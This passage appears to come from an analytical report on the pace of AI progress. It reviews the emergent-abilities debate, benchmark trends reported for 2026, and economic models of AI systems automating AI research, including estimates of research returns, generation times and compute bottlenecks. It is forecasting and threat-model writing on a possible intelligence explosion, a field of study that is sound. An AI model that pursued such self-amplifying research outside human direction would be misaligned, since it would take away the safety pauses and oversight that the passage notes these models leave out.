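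In 2022 and 2023, researchers argued over how much of the apparent suddenness in large language models' progress had this cause. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper listed dozens of examples, including multi-digit arithmetic, where models scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes and then improved sharply.

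Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the choice of scoring rule produced most of the effect. A test that accepts only exact answers gives a sum with one wrong digit the same score as gibberish. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct answers, scores rose smoothly with model size. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities they found in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under one of two scoring rules. They also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsher scoring rule.

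Later work restored part of the original claim. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even when scores gave partial credit. But *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell and colleagues, 2024) found that extra training on a task shifts this kind of threshold to weaker models. In some cases, this made it possible to predict when an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. So scoring explains many of the reported jumps, but not all. The rest are jumps in particular abilities, which developers can partly foresee if they know what to look for.

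### The record for 2026

Several organisations publish relevant measures of AI progress. The ARC Prize foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles whose rules and goals the player has to discover, and reports its latest major result in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026). The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and describes its trend in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates models' time horizons. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes half the time. METR most recently revised its method in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks performance on hacking tasks in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber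 capability advancing?* (2026).

| Series | Earlier reading | Later reading | Compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, best score on the like-for-like test | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | Test too new to have one |
| ECI, best score | 150 (August 2025) | 167 (September 2026) | On trend |
| METR 50% time horizon | 320 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, tested March 2026) | Beyond what the tasks could measure reliably |
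| AISI cyber tasks | Earlier trend lines | Two models "substantially exceeded" them (May 2026) | Above trend |

Scores on **ARC-AGI-3** are the nearest thing to a jump. ARC Prize announced the test on 25 March and still described it as hard for AI when awarding a prize for work submitted by the end of June (ARC Prize, 2026). On 3 September, OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 per cent, which ARC Prize called "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities".

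Between those results, however, ARC Prize measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.16 per cent on 24 July. If the scores are treated as success rates, the odds of success rose from about 1 in 200 in March to 0.43 in July and 1.7 in September, roughly tripling every month in both intervals. That is extremely fast but shows no sign of a sudden break. The comparison is approximate because the test also rewards solving puzzles in few moves. By AI Impacts' rule, using a straight line through the March and July scores, Astra arrived about three months early. Two earlier scores make a very weak trend, but these results don't resemble a ten-year jump.

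Much larger leaps came from changing the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it saves. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter on the same day. As TNW pointed out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, it scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result on the Standard harness.

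OpenAI had already reported, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that similar settings tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Sol's official score was only 7.8 per cent because the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move. Many news reports compared that score with Astra's 99.9 per cent, but the gap reflects both a better model and a more generous test. The effect of the harness also matters in practice because it is a small overhang, an ability the model already had that a change of settings released at once.

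ARC Prize also noticed a threshold within individual puzzles. Once a model had worked out the rules of a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves even when it succeeded. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels. Understanding of a single puzzle may therefore come suddenly, while the average score across many puzzles rises more smoothly, unless the puzzles all depend on the same missing ability.

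Progress after Astra has looked more ordinary. OpenAI launched its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The company claimed a gain of 5.2 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, as IBTimes UK reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch found that growth sped up by about 90 per cent around April 2024, to about 15 points a year; a later estimate was 14. Adding 15 points a year to GPT-5's score gives 166 for September 2026, and Astra scored 167. Astra was therefore almost exactly on the broader trend, even though it more than doubled the best score on ARC-AGI-3 in six weeks. The index averages many tests, which smooths out leaps in any one of them. This makes it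 a better guide to general ability than any single test, but it could also hide a jump in one ability with large consequences.

Companies may have more capable models internally than the public has seen. METR investigated progress at Anthropic in autumn 2026 and published a heavily redacted report. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz says the public models alone can fit a single jump followed by a return to the old rate, but the unreleased ones suggest a sustained acceleration. This can be consistent with the steady trend Epoch found, which tracks the best released model from any company. A single company can speed up by catching up with its rivals, and its unreleased models become public late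 or never. However, the range is wide, and outsiders cannot check the redacted evidence.

GPT-4's 50 per cent time horizon was 3.5 minutes. In METR's January 2026 figures, time horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Part of this apparent acceleration may come from how the horizon is measured. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A small gain in ability can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger gain.

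That stretch of easy gains can't explain all of the acceleration. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was already at 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. That is a doubling every 3.7 months, or about every 4.3 months if METR's later correction lowered only the second figure, by the maximum of 20 per cent. Two models are limited evidence, but both doubling times are well below the older doubling time of roughly 196 days, or six and a half months.

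By May 2026, the best models had reached 16 hours, above which METR considered its measurements unreliable, so it could have missed a jump or a slowdown beyond that point. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November update is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Growth remained exponential on tasks whose results a computer can check (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models did much worse on tasks that depend on judgement. METR's staff did not consider any of the evaluations that the models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

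Other evidence from late 2026 shows a similar gap between how AI performs on tests and on the job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on benchmarks with records of how OpenAI's staff use AI. From June to October, the length of real research tasks that AI could handle at 80 per cent reliability, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50 per cent, grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. A few months of data from one company can't settle the matter, but they give reason to doubt that a leap on a benchmark means a similar leap in usefulness.

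**Cyber tasks.** AISI's two models are the best evidence in the table of results rising above an established trend. Under AI Impacts' method, a single point far above the trend line counts as a jump, but two in a row are a reason to draw a new, steeper line. AISI's finding fits either a jump or faster growth, and results from later models are needed to tell which.

### Beyond human level

Most of these measures depend on human performance, so they become less useful as AI surpasses it. METR's measure relies on how long a skilled person takes to do a task, and a score on ARC-AGI-3 cannot exceed 100 per cent. Chess ratings are an exception because they come from games between programs and so have no human ceiling. Between 1984 and 2018, the best programs went from well below the strongest human players to far above them, and AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten years of progress along the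 way, including around human level. However, chess is a narrow game, and chess programs did not write their own successors.

The rarity of big historical jumps is also less reassuring than it sounds, because AI Impacts measured jumps in years of earlier progress. At 15 ECI points a year, a ten-year jump in AI today would be 150 points, more than three times the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. A much smaller jump would be enough to upset the world. A four-year jump, like the one in computer chess in 2008, would be 60 points, which is still more than that distance. Nothing close to this has happened in the ECI's public record, but a history of jumps equal to decades or centuries of progress gives little guidance on how often smaller ones occur.

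The record for 2026 therefore counts against the idea that AI based on language models usually advances by huge, general leaps. It is compatible with particular abilities arriving within months, and with steady growth fast enough to take AI through the range of human ability quickly. It has little bearing on Byrnes's scenario, since a new kind of AI would start its own trend. It also can't show whether the present pace will hold once AI systems do most of the research, because every trend here comes from a period when people still directed that work.

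## When AI research done by AI speeds itself up

So far, people have done most AI research, and its pace has depended on how many of them there were and how well they worked. If AI systems take over the research, its pace will depend on how good those systems are, so each improvement to them will affect how quickly the next one comes. Progress could then accelerate, hold steady or slow down, depending on how much more effort each improvement takes than the last.

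### Around the loop

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine a version of this loop in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They assume that AI can do all the research on software and that the supply of chips stays fixed. They use "software" to mean everything that improves AI apart from the chips, including network designs, training methods, data and the programs that let a model use tools.

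Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which a growing AI workforce keeps building better AI. That workforce can be large from the start, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy, and a company can use the same chips for both. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies at once. Each software improvement then lets those chips run more copies, faster copies or more capable ones.

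The effective workforce can be smaller than the number of AI copies. If an AI has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do only as much work as a few thousand experts. But the thinking time needed also falls as the software improves.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the loop with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two AIs need three months to write six papers, and four AIs need four and a half months to write 18. Progress slows because the number of papers needed triples each time, while the number of AIs only doubles.

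Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. Two AIs finish the second doubling in a month and a half, and four AIs finish the third in just over a month. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so any number of doublings fits into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the effort needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the workforce.

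### The condition for acceleration

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* expresses the same contest as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. An AI that works on itself adds to the optimisation power as it gets better, so its progress speeds up unless recalcitrance rises quickly enough to cancel this out.

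Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats an AI's self-improvement as an investment and asks how much extra thinking power the AI gains from the thinking it puts in. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) points out that Yudkowsky drew his evidence from chess programs, human evolution and economic growth, and left open whether an explosion would last years or seconds.

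Recent models use a quantity that researchers can try to estimate from past data. Let *E* be all the research effort spent on AI software so far, and let *S* be the level of the software. *S* doubles whenever an improvement is as useful for research as running twice as many copies on the same chips. The models assume that

*S* = *E*ʳ

Here *r* is the returns to software research, or the number of times software doubles when cumulative effort doubles. If AI does all the research, the effort added per unit of time is proportional to *S*. In suitable units, d*E*/d*t* = *S*, which gives

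growth rate of *S* = *r* × *S*^(1 − 1/*r*)

If *r* is above 1, the exponent is positive, so the growth rate rises as the software improves. If *r* is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant, and if *r* is below 1, it falls. In Bostrom's terms, an *r* above 1 means that the recalcitrance of each additional unit of software falls as the software gets better.

Counting doublings leads to the same condition. *S* doubles when *E* grows by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before. The workforce is also twice as large, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes four months.

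| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings (months) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 124 months |
| 1 | 1.00 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4, 3.6, 3.2, 2.8, 2.5 | 16 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 4, 2.8, 2, 1.4, 1 | 11 months |

At *r* = 2, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 4 / (1 − 0.71), or about 14 months. The software is about 68 times better than at the start after 12 months, about 430 times better after 13, and infinitely good less than three weeks later. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. At *r* = 1.2, the equations also reach infinity, but only after about three years, and the first few doublings look much like steady exponential growth.

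There must be a limit to what software can achieve on a given set of chips, since even the cleverest program could not make a pocket calculator do the thinking of a top expert. As software approaches this limit, further research yields less and *r* falls. Growth slows once *r* drops below 1 and stops when it reaches zero.

The human population has followed part of such a course. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, note that it took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and that the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, bringing it to 6.4 billion in 2000. More people meant more ideas for growing food, which supported still more people. Population growth has since slowed, and no further doubling is in sight. For AI, the practical question is how far software can improve before its progress slows too.

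### Estimating *r* from past research

If software and research effort both grow at steady rates, *r* is the growth rate of software divided by that of research effort. Estimates of *r* use data from human research, because a unit of effort counts the same in the formula whether it comes from a human or an AI. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on estimates by Epoch AI, which compared gains in efficiency with the number of researchers in each field.

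The best data come from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch's central estimate of *r* for computer vision is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates elsewhere are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for how efficiently trial-and-error learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. A preliminary analysis suggested that *r* for language models was at least as high as for computer vision.

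Most of these figures are above 1, but they measure only efficiency gains. New software also makes models more capable, and techniques applied after the main training run add further gains. Eth and Davidson think each of these effects could raise *r* by up to a factor of two, so they estimate it is now about 1 to 4.

The data have several weaknesses. A count of researchers ignores changes in their average ability. The computer vision figures measure the computing power needed to train a model, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on the computing power needed to run one. Eth and Davidson also make a rough estimate of 4 for algorithms in general by dividing a median efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year by growth in computing jobs and degrees of about 7 per cent. But they urge particular caution about this estimate, and nearly half the families of algorithms in that analysis hardly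 improved.

A more serious problem is that computing power grew throughout the period. More chips let researchers run more experiments, so some of the progress attributed to people in the formula may have come from hardware. Each new scale of hardware also made new easy discoveries possible, which wouldn't happen with a fixed supply of chips. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a loop without new chips.

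The formula could also be wrong. It assumes that each doubling of effort produces the same number of doublings in software, at least for a while. Many technologies have roughly followed this pattern, and it fits the theory that researchers find the easy ideas first. But Eth and Davidson acknowledge that an error in this assumption could overturn their analysis. They conclude that an explosion through software alone is "at least decently likely". Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance that this loop would accelerate at about 50 per cent, assuming that people don't deliberately slow it down.

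Davidson and Houlden make the adjustments explicit, starting from Epoch's figure for computer vision.

| What each step takes into account | Running estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Gains from techniques used after the main training run | 4 |
| No growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
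| No new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Easier discoveries already made by about 2030 | 1.2 |

The final figure depends heavily on judgement. In the second row, for example, they double *r* because they estimate that doubling training efficiency is as useful as doubling the number of copies twice. Small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 doublings and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, so they settled on 2. With the other steps unchanged, using 1.7 gives a final *r* of about 1.0, right on the threshold, and using 2.5 gives about 1.5. The evidence therefore suggests that *r* could be above 1, but can't show that it is.

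### How much progress might fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden then ask how large an explosion would be. They imagine that a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally able AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. They simulate what happens next many times, drawing four inputs at random from these ranges:

- **Initial speed-up:** software progress becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8.
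- **Returns to research:** *r* starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- **Limits of software:** training can become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient (6 to 16 factors of ten) before reaching its limit.
- **Gains from extra researchers:** doubling the workforce doubles the pace of research only 0.15 to 0.6 times over, with a median of 0.3.

The initial speed-up is far smaller than the 900-fold increase in research labour, because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work and must share the same chips for experiments. A simple economic formula gave a speed-up of about 15. Five surveyed AI researchers expected overall AI progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden converted this range to a typical figure of 10 for software, but chose a median of 8 to be cautious.

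The last input also makes acceleration much gentler than in the earlier table. If its value is *p*, each doubling takes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the one before. With *r* = 2 and *p* = 0.3, that factor is 0.90 instead of 0.71. If the first doubling took four months, growth would become infinite after about 40 months instead of 14.

The least certain input is how far software is from its limits. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first AI able to automate AI research needs about 10,000 times as much computation to train as a human brain uses in 30 years of learning, so matching the brain's efficiency would provide four factors of ten. They then list ways to do better than the brain, such as learning from far more examples, using better teaching material, escaping biological constraints and sharing knowledge directly between copies. Multiplying their guesses for each gives another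 4 to 14 factors of ten, and they cut the upper figure to 10 in case some of the gains overlap. The largest efficiency gain they could find in Epoch's records was about two factors of ten over three years, far below the upper end of their range.

The paper measures its results in years of recent AI progress, and attributes about half of that progress to software and half to more computing power. Since computing power stays fixed in the model, three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

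| Amount of AI progress | Chance of fitting into one year | Chance of fitting into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden say that readers should take at most one digit of these figures seriously. The forecast is more cautious than Bostrom's view that a transition of days or weeks is plausible, but more aggressive than the view of Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold.

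Most of the compression comes from the initial speed-up, as one can see by setting every input in the model to its median. By their measure, software had recently been doubling every three months, so an eightfold speed-up cuts this to 11 days. The doubling time falls to about 10 days over the next few months, then starts to lengthen as *r* drops below 1. The first year brings about 26 doublings, or a little over three years of overall progress. If *r* instead starts at 0.8, progress slows from the beginning, but the first year still brings nearly two years' worth.

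So a year of very fast progress doesn't require self-sustaining acceleration if full automation brings a large initial boost. That boost would be smaller if weaker AI systems had already sped up research and made the easier discoveries. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which automation arrives gradually and found that their broad conclusion still held. All versions assume that the company never pauses to check that its systems are safe or to let people understand them.

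### The time each generation takes

These equations treat improvement as continuous, so every discovery immediately speeds up the search for the next. In reality, researchers have to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of this cycle the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether growth can approach infinity.

If each generation of AI takes at least a month to produce the next, no more than 12 generations fit into a year. Each generation adds a finite improvement, so the year's total improvement is also finite, however large. A finite-time singularity therefore requires generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period.

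Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if the generation times have a finite sum and the improvements add up without limit. If the generations last 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, they all fit into two years, and even a fixed improvement in each generation would produce a singularity. But if they last 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, their total length grows without limit, and no singularity can occur, however much better each generation is than the last.

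The earlier example with *r* = 2 changes a lot if discoveries accumulate during each month but improve the workforce only at the end of it.

| Time since the start | Continuous improvement | Monthly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 68 times the starting level | 20 times |
| 14 months | Already infinite | 73 times |
| 16 months | – | About 780 times |
| 18 months | – | About 370,000 times |

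The delay removes the singularity, but growth is still explosive by ordinary standards. Ord regards this kind of growth, faster than exponential but without a singularity, as the default once growth starts to accelerate. His equations use *r* differently, for the exponent to which current capability is raised to give the speed of improvement, but the threshold is also 1.

A model can complete some rounds of the loop in seconds by rewriting the program that connects it to its tools, but Ord expects such gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Training a new large model takes months, though Eth and Davidson suggest that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could make each run three times as fast and still have a tenfold gain left for building a better model. Davidson and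 Houlden added this trade-off to their simulation, and the probabilities changed by no more than two percentage points.

Ord argues that generation times could fall a long way but will probably reach a floor. He sketches a course that starts with exponential growth at human speed, then accelerates, settles into exponential growth at machine speed, and finally plateaus. This rules out the most extreme curves but leaves a fast takeoff possible. Even if AI made research only ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human rate.

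Burtsev reaches a similar conclusion in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) using a reproduction number, which has the same threshold of 1 as *k* in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile. This number measures how much a small gain in capability raises future research productivity relative to how much harder the gain makes further progress. Cunningham and colleagues derive a closely related threshold in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

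The length of a development cycle limits how quickly the effect of a gain can grow. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and a cycle takes three months, the effect can grow by at most half every three months. Extra researchers or money can raise that limit only by shortening the cycle or increasing the reproduction number. Burtsev also shows that fast progress doesn't prove there is a self-amplifying loop, because heavy spending can produce fast progress even when the reproduction number is below 1. A loop could also pass the threshold of 1 well before anybody noticed an acceleration.

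### When several loops feed one another

A feedback loop that would fade on its own can still be part of a larger one that accelerates. In Burtsev's model, this can happen when companies learn from one another. Suppose a gain at either of two laboratories leads to a gain 0.7 times as large there in the next cycle, and one 0.4 times as large at its rival. Each laboratory's own reproduction number is 0.7, which is below 1, but together they reach 1.1. Published research and staff who change jobs could therefore strengthen the loop, and secrecy could weaken it.

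*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the whole economy. It models a network of research sectors in which discoveries in one raise productivity in others; for example, better software speeds up chip design. It also includes a financial loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes faster than exponential if the technological and financial loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

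In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. This shows that software needn't pass the threshold on its own, but it is weaker evidence for a fast takeoff, because most of those six years could pass before growth became extreme, and physical industries have long generation times. Ord also points out that such models measure how cheaply AI can do human-level research, so they describe an explosion in the amount of labour more than in intelligence. More labour may do little for skills that nobody knows how to test automatically.

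The authors found that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if the automation of tasks advances quickly enough. Whether it would is a separate question.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the whole approach in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He argues that an intelligence explosion needs growth to keep accelerating for a long time, but that research normally becomes less productive as people use up the easier ideas. He thinks a claim this far outside ordinary experience needs strong evidence, and that its supporters haven't provided it.

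Thorstad's main evidence is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They found that doubling chip density every two years had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell in farming, medicine and the American economy as a whole, and growth continued only because the number of researchers kept rising. Thorstad adds that huge increases in computing power have often brought much smaller gains in performance, for example in chess.

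Falling research productivity doesn't by itself mean the loop would fade, because *r* already accounts for it. Between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, chip density doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Dividing the doublings in density by the doublings in effort gives an *r* of about 5. Each doubling in density took more work than the last, but if better chips had produced proportionally more chip researchers, the workforce would have grown faster than the work each doubling required. Davidson's estimates for computing hardware are similar, at about 5 to 7.

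The rest of Bloom and colleagues' evidence is less favourable to an explosion. Across the whole economy, research effort has grown faster than productivity, which puts *r* below 1. Davidson and Houlden accept that returns diminish more steeply in most fields than they have so far in software, and lower their estimate of *r* because software may come to resemble those fields. The dispute is about how long software will remain unusual. Thorstad's point that growth has to *keep* accelerating is strongest here, because we can't tell from a decade of data on human research what *r* will be once software is a thousand times better.

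The argument from chess is less convincing because it depends on the scale used to measure playing strength. Ord explains that the usual chess rating is logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds of beating a given opponent. Measuring improvements by how many copies of a researcher they are equivalent to avoids an arbitrary scale of intelligence, but someone still has to judge how many ordinary researchers a more capable one is worth. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of *r* depends heavily on that judgement.

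Even if Thorstad is right that growth would not keep accelerating, a large burst of progress remains possible. Eth and Davidson work through a case with *r* = 0.7, in which software first doubles in a month and each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before. The first five doublings take about 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software becomes about 30 times better in ten months. They very roughly compare this burst to a year of recent AI progress from software, chips and spending combined, but the burst would start with systems that can already do all the work of AI researchers.

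## What can slow the loop: compute, data and tasks AI cannot do

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 per cent of the work while people do the rest at their old pace. If AI works ten times as fast as people did, the project takes 19 days, and if it works a hundred times as fast, about 11. Even if AI did its share instantly, people would still need ten days, so the project could never go more than ten times as fast as before.

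Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If people must still do a fraction *h* of the work at their old pace, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1/*h*. Fitting two years of AI progress into eight months is a threefold speed-up, so *h* must be below a third. Fitting three years into three months is a twelvefold speed-up, so *h* must be below about 8 per cent. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old pace, that would rule out the second speed-up but not the first.

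The ceiling rises if AI gradually learns the remaining tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by assuming that better technology both lets the same chips do more research and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share halved with every doubling of the technology, it would fall from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, and the ceiling would rise from 10 to 20 and then 40. Progress could keep accelerating if the share fell quickly enough, but if it stopped falling at 5 per cent, the ceiling would stay at 20.

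Nobody knows which tasks will take longest to automate. Chan and colleagues say that data on this are missing, but they mention that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Judging which questions to pursue may also be among the last tasks to be automated. Outsiders can hardly track AI's progress at this, since in January 2026 CSET knew of no benchmark for coming up with research ideas or directing a research programme.

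### Chips for experiments

AI research also needs chips, because researchers usually test an idea by training a model with it. If the number of chips is fixed, millions of AIs doing research will have to share the chips that a few thousand people use now.

How much a shortage of chips would slow the loop depends on whether chips and research labour are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if careful thought can replace experiments, for example by picking the one test that makes ten others unnecessary. They are complements if extra researchers achieve little without extra experiments, just as extra bakers achieve little once every oven is full.

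Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. If chips and labour have equal weight, a standard formula is

research effort = (½ × chips^*s* + ½ × labour^*s*)^(1/*s*), where *s* = 1 − 1/σ

The table shows what happens if labour grows a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same.

| σ | Growth in research effort | Growth with unlimited labour |
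|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 times | Unlimited |
| 1 | 32 times | Unlimited |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| Close to 0 | Almost none | Almost none |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If chips can easily replace labour, the companies should have bought far more computation per employee as a result.

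They did, and the estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes chips and labour strong substitutes. But this calculation treats a unit of computation as equally useful in every year. Researchers may need tests close in size to the largest current models, and those models have grown enormously. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation, replacing raw computation with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford. The price of such an experiment had risen faster than salaries, and the new estimate of σ was −0.10. σ cannot be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value near zero would make labour and experiments almost perfect complements.

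If σ is above 1, an explosion is possible if the returns to research are high enough. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to become so much easier to find as software improves that even a fixed number of human researchers would produce runaway growth. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

Their data are too limited to show which of the two is right. They have only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and they pieced together many of the salaries from job advertisements and similar sources. When they calculated the price of computation differently as a check, the estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89. That is just below 1, on the complements side, but its margin of error includes 1.

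The weakest number is the amount of computation used for research. Whitfill and Wu assume it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, with 90 per cent of research and development computing going to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. Part of the gap may come from different definitions. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but a changing ratio could badly distort the estimate for near-frontier experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with seven others, calls the pair's earlier findings inconclusive.

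More efficient software doesn't remove this bottleneck if tests must stay close to the frontier. It reduces the computation each experiment needs, but it also makes the frontier model more powerful for the same computation, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Better prediction from small tests could help: if a run a thousandth of the full size reliably predicted the full-size result, the same chips could support a thousand times as many useful tests. But this would be a one-time gain, and to keep research accelerating, AI would have to keep learning from ever smaller tests. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but say it is unclear whether experiments must grow along with the frontier.

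### Methods that pay off only at scale

Growing computing power may also have made new algorithms look better than they would have on a fixed stock of chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements one by one from a small modern model and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same performance. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, they accounted for less than a hundredfold gain, including estimates from other research for changes the team couldn't test.

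They found most of the missing gain by comparing designs at different sizes. The Transformer, the design behind current language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM from 2017 onwards. In their experiments, the LSTM needed about eight times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. If the trend is extrapolated to 2017 computing budgets, the Transformer's advantage is about 77 times. At 2023 budgets, even an early Transformer would have an advantage of about 352 times.

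A better rule for dividing computation between larger models and more training data brought another 3.7-fold gain at the 2023 scale. In total, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold improvement, or nearly 12 doublings. More than ten of those doublings came from the Transformer and the new rule, whose benefits grow with scale.

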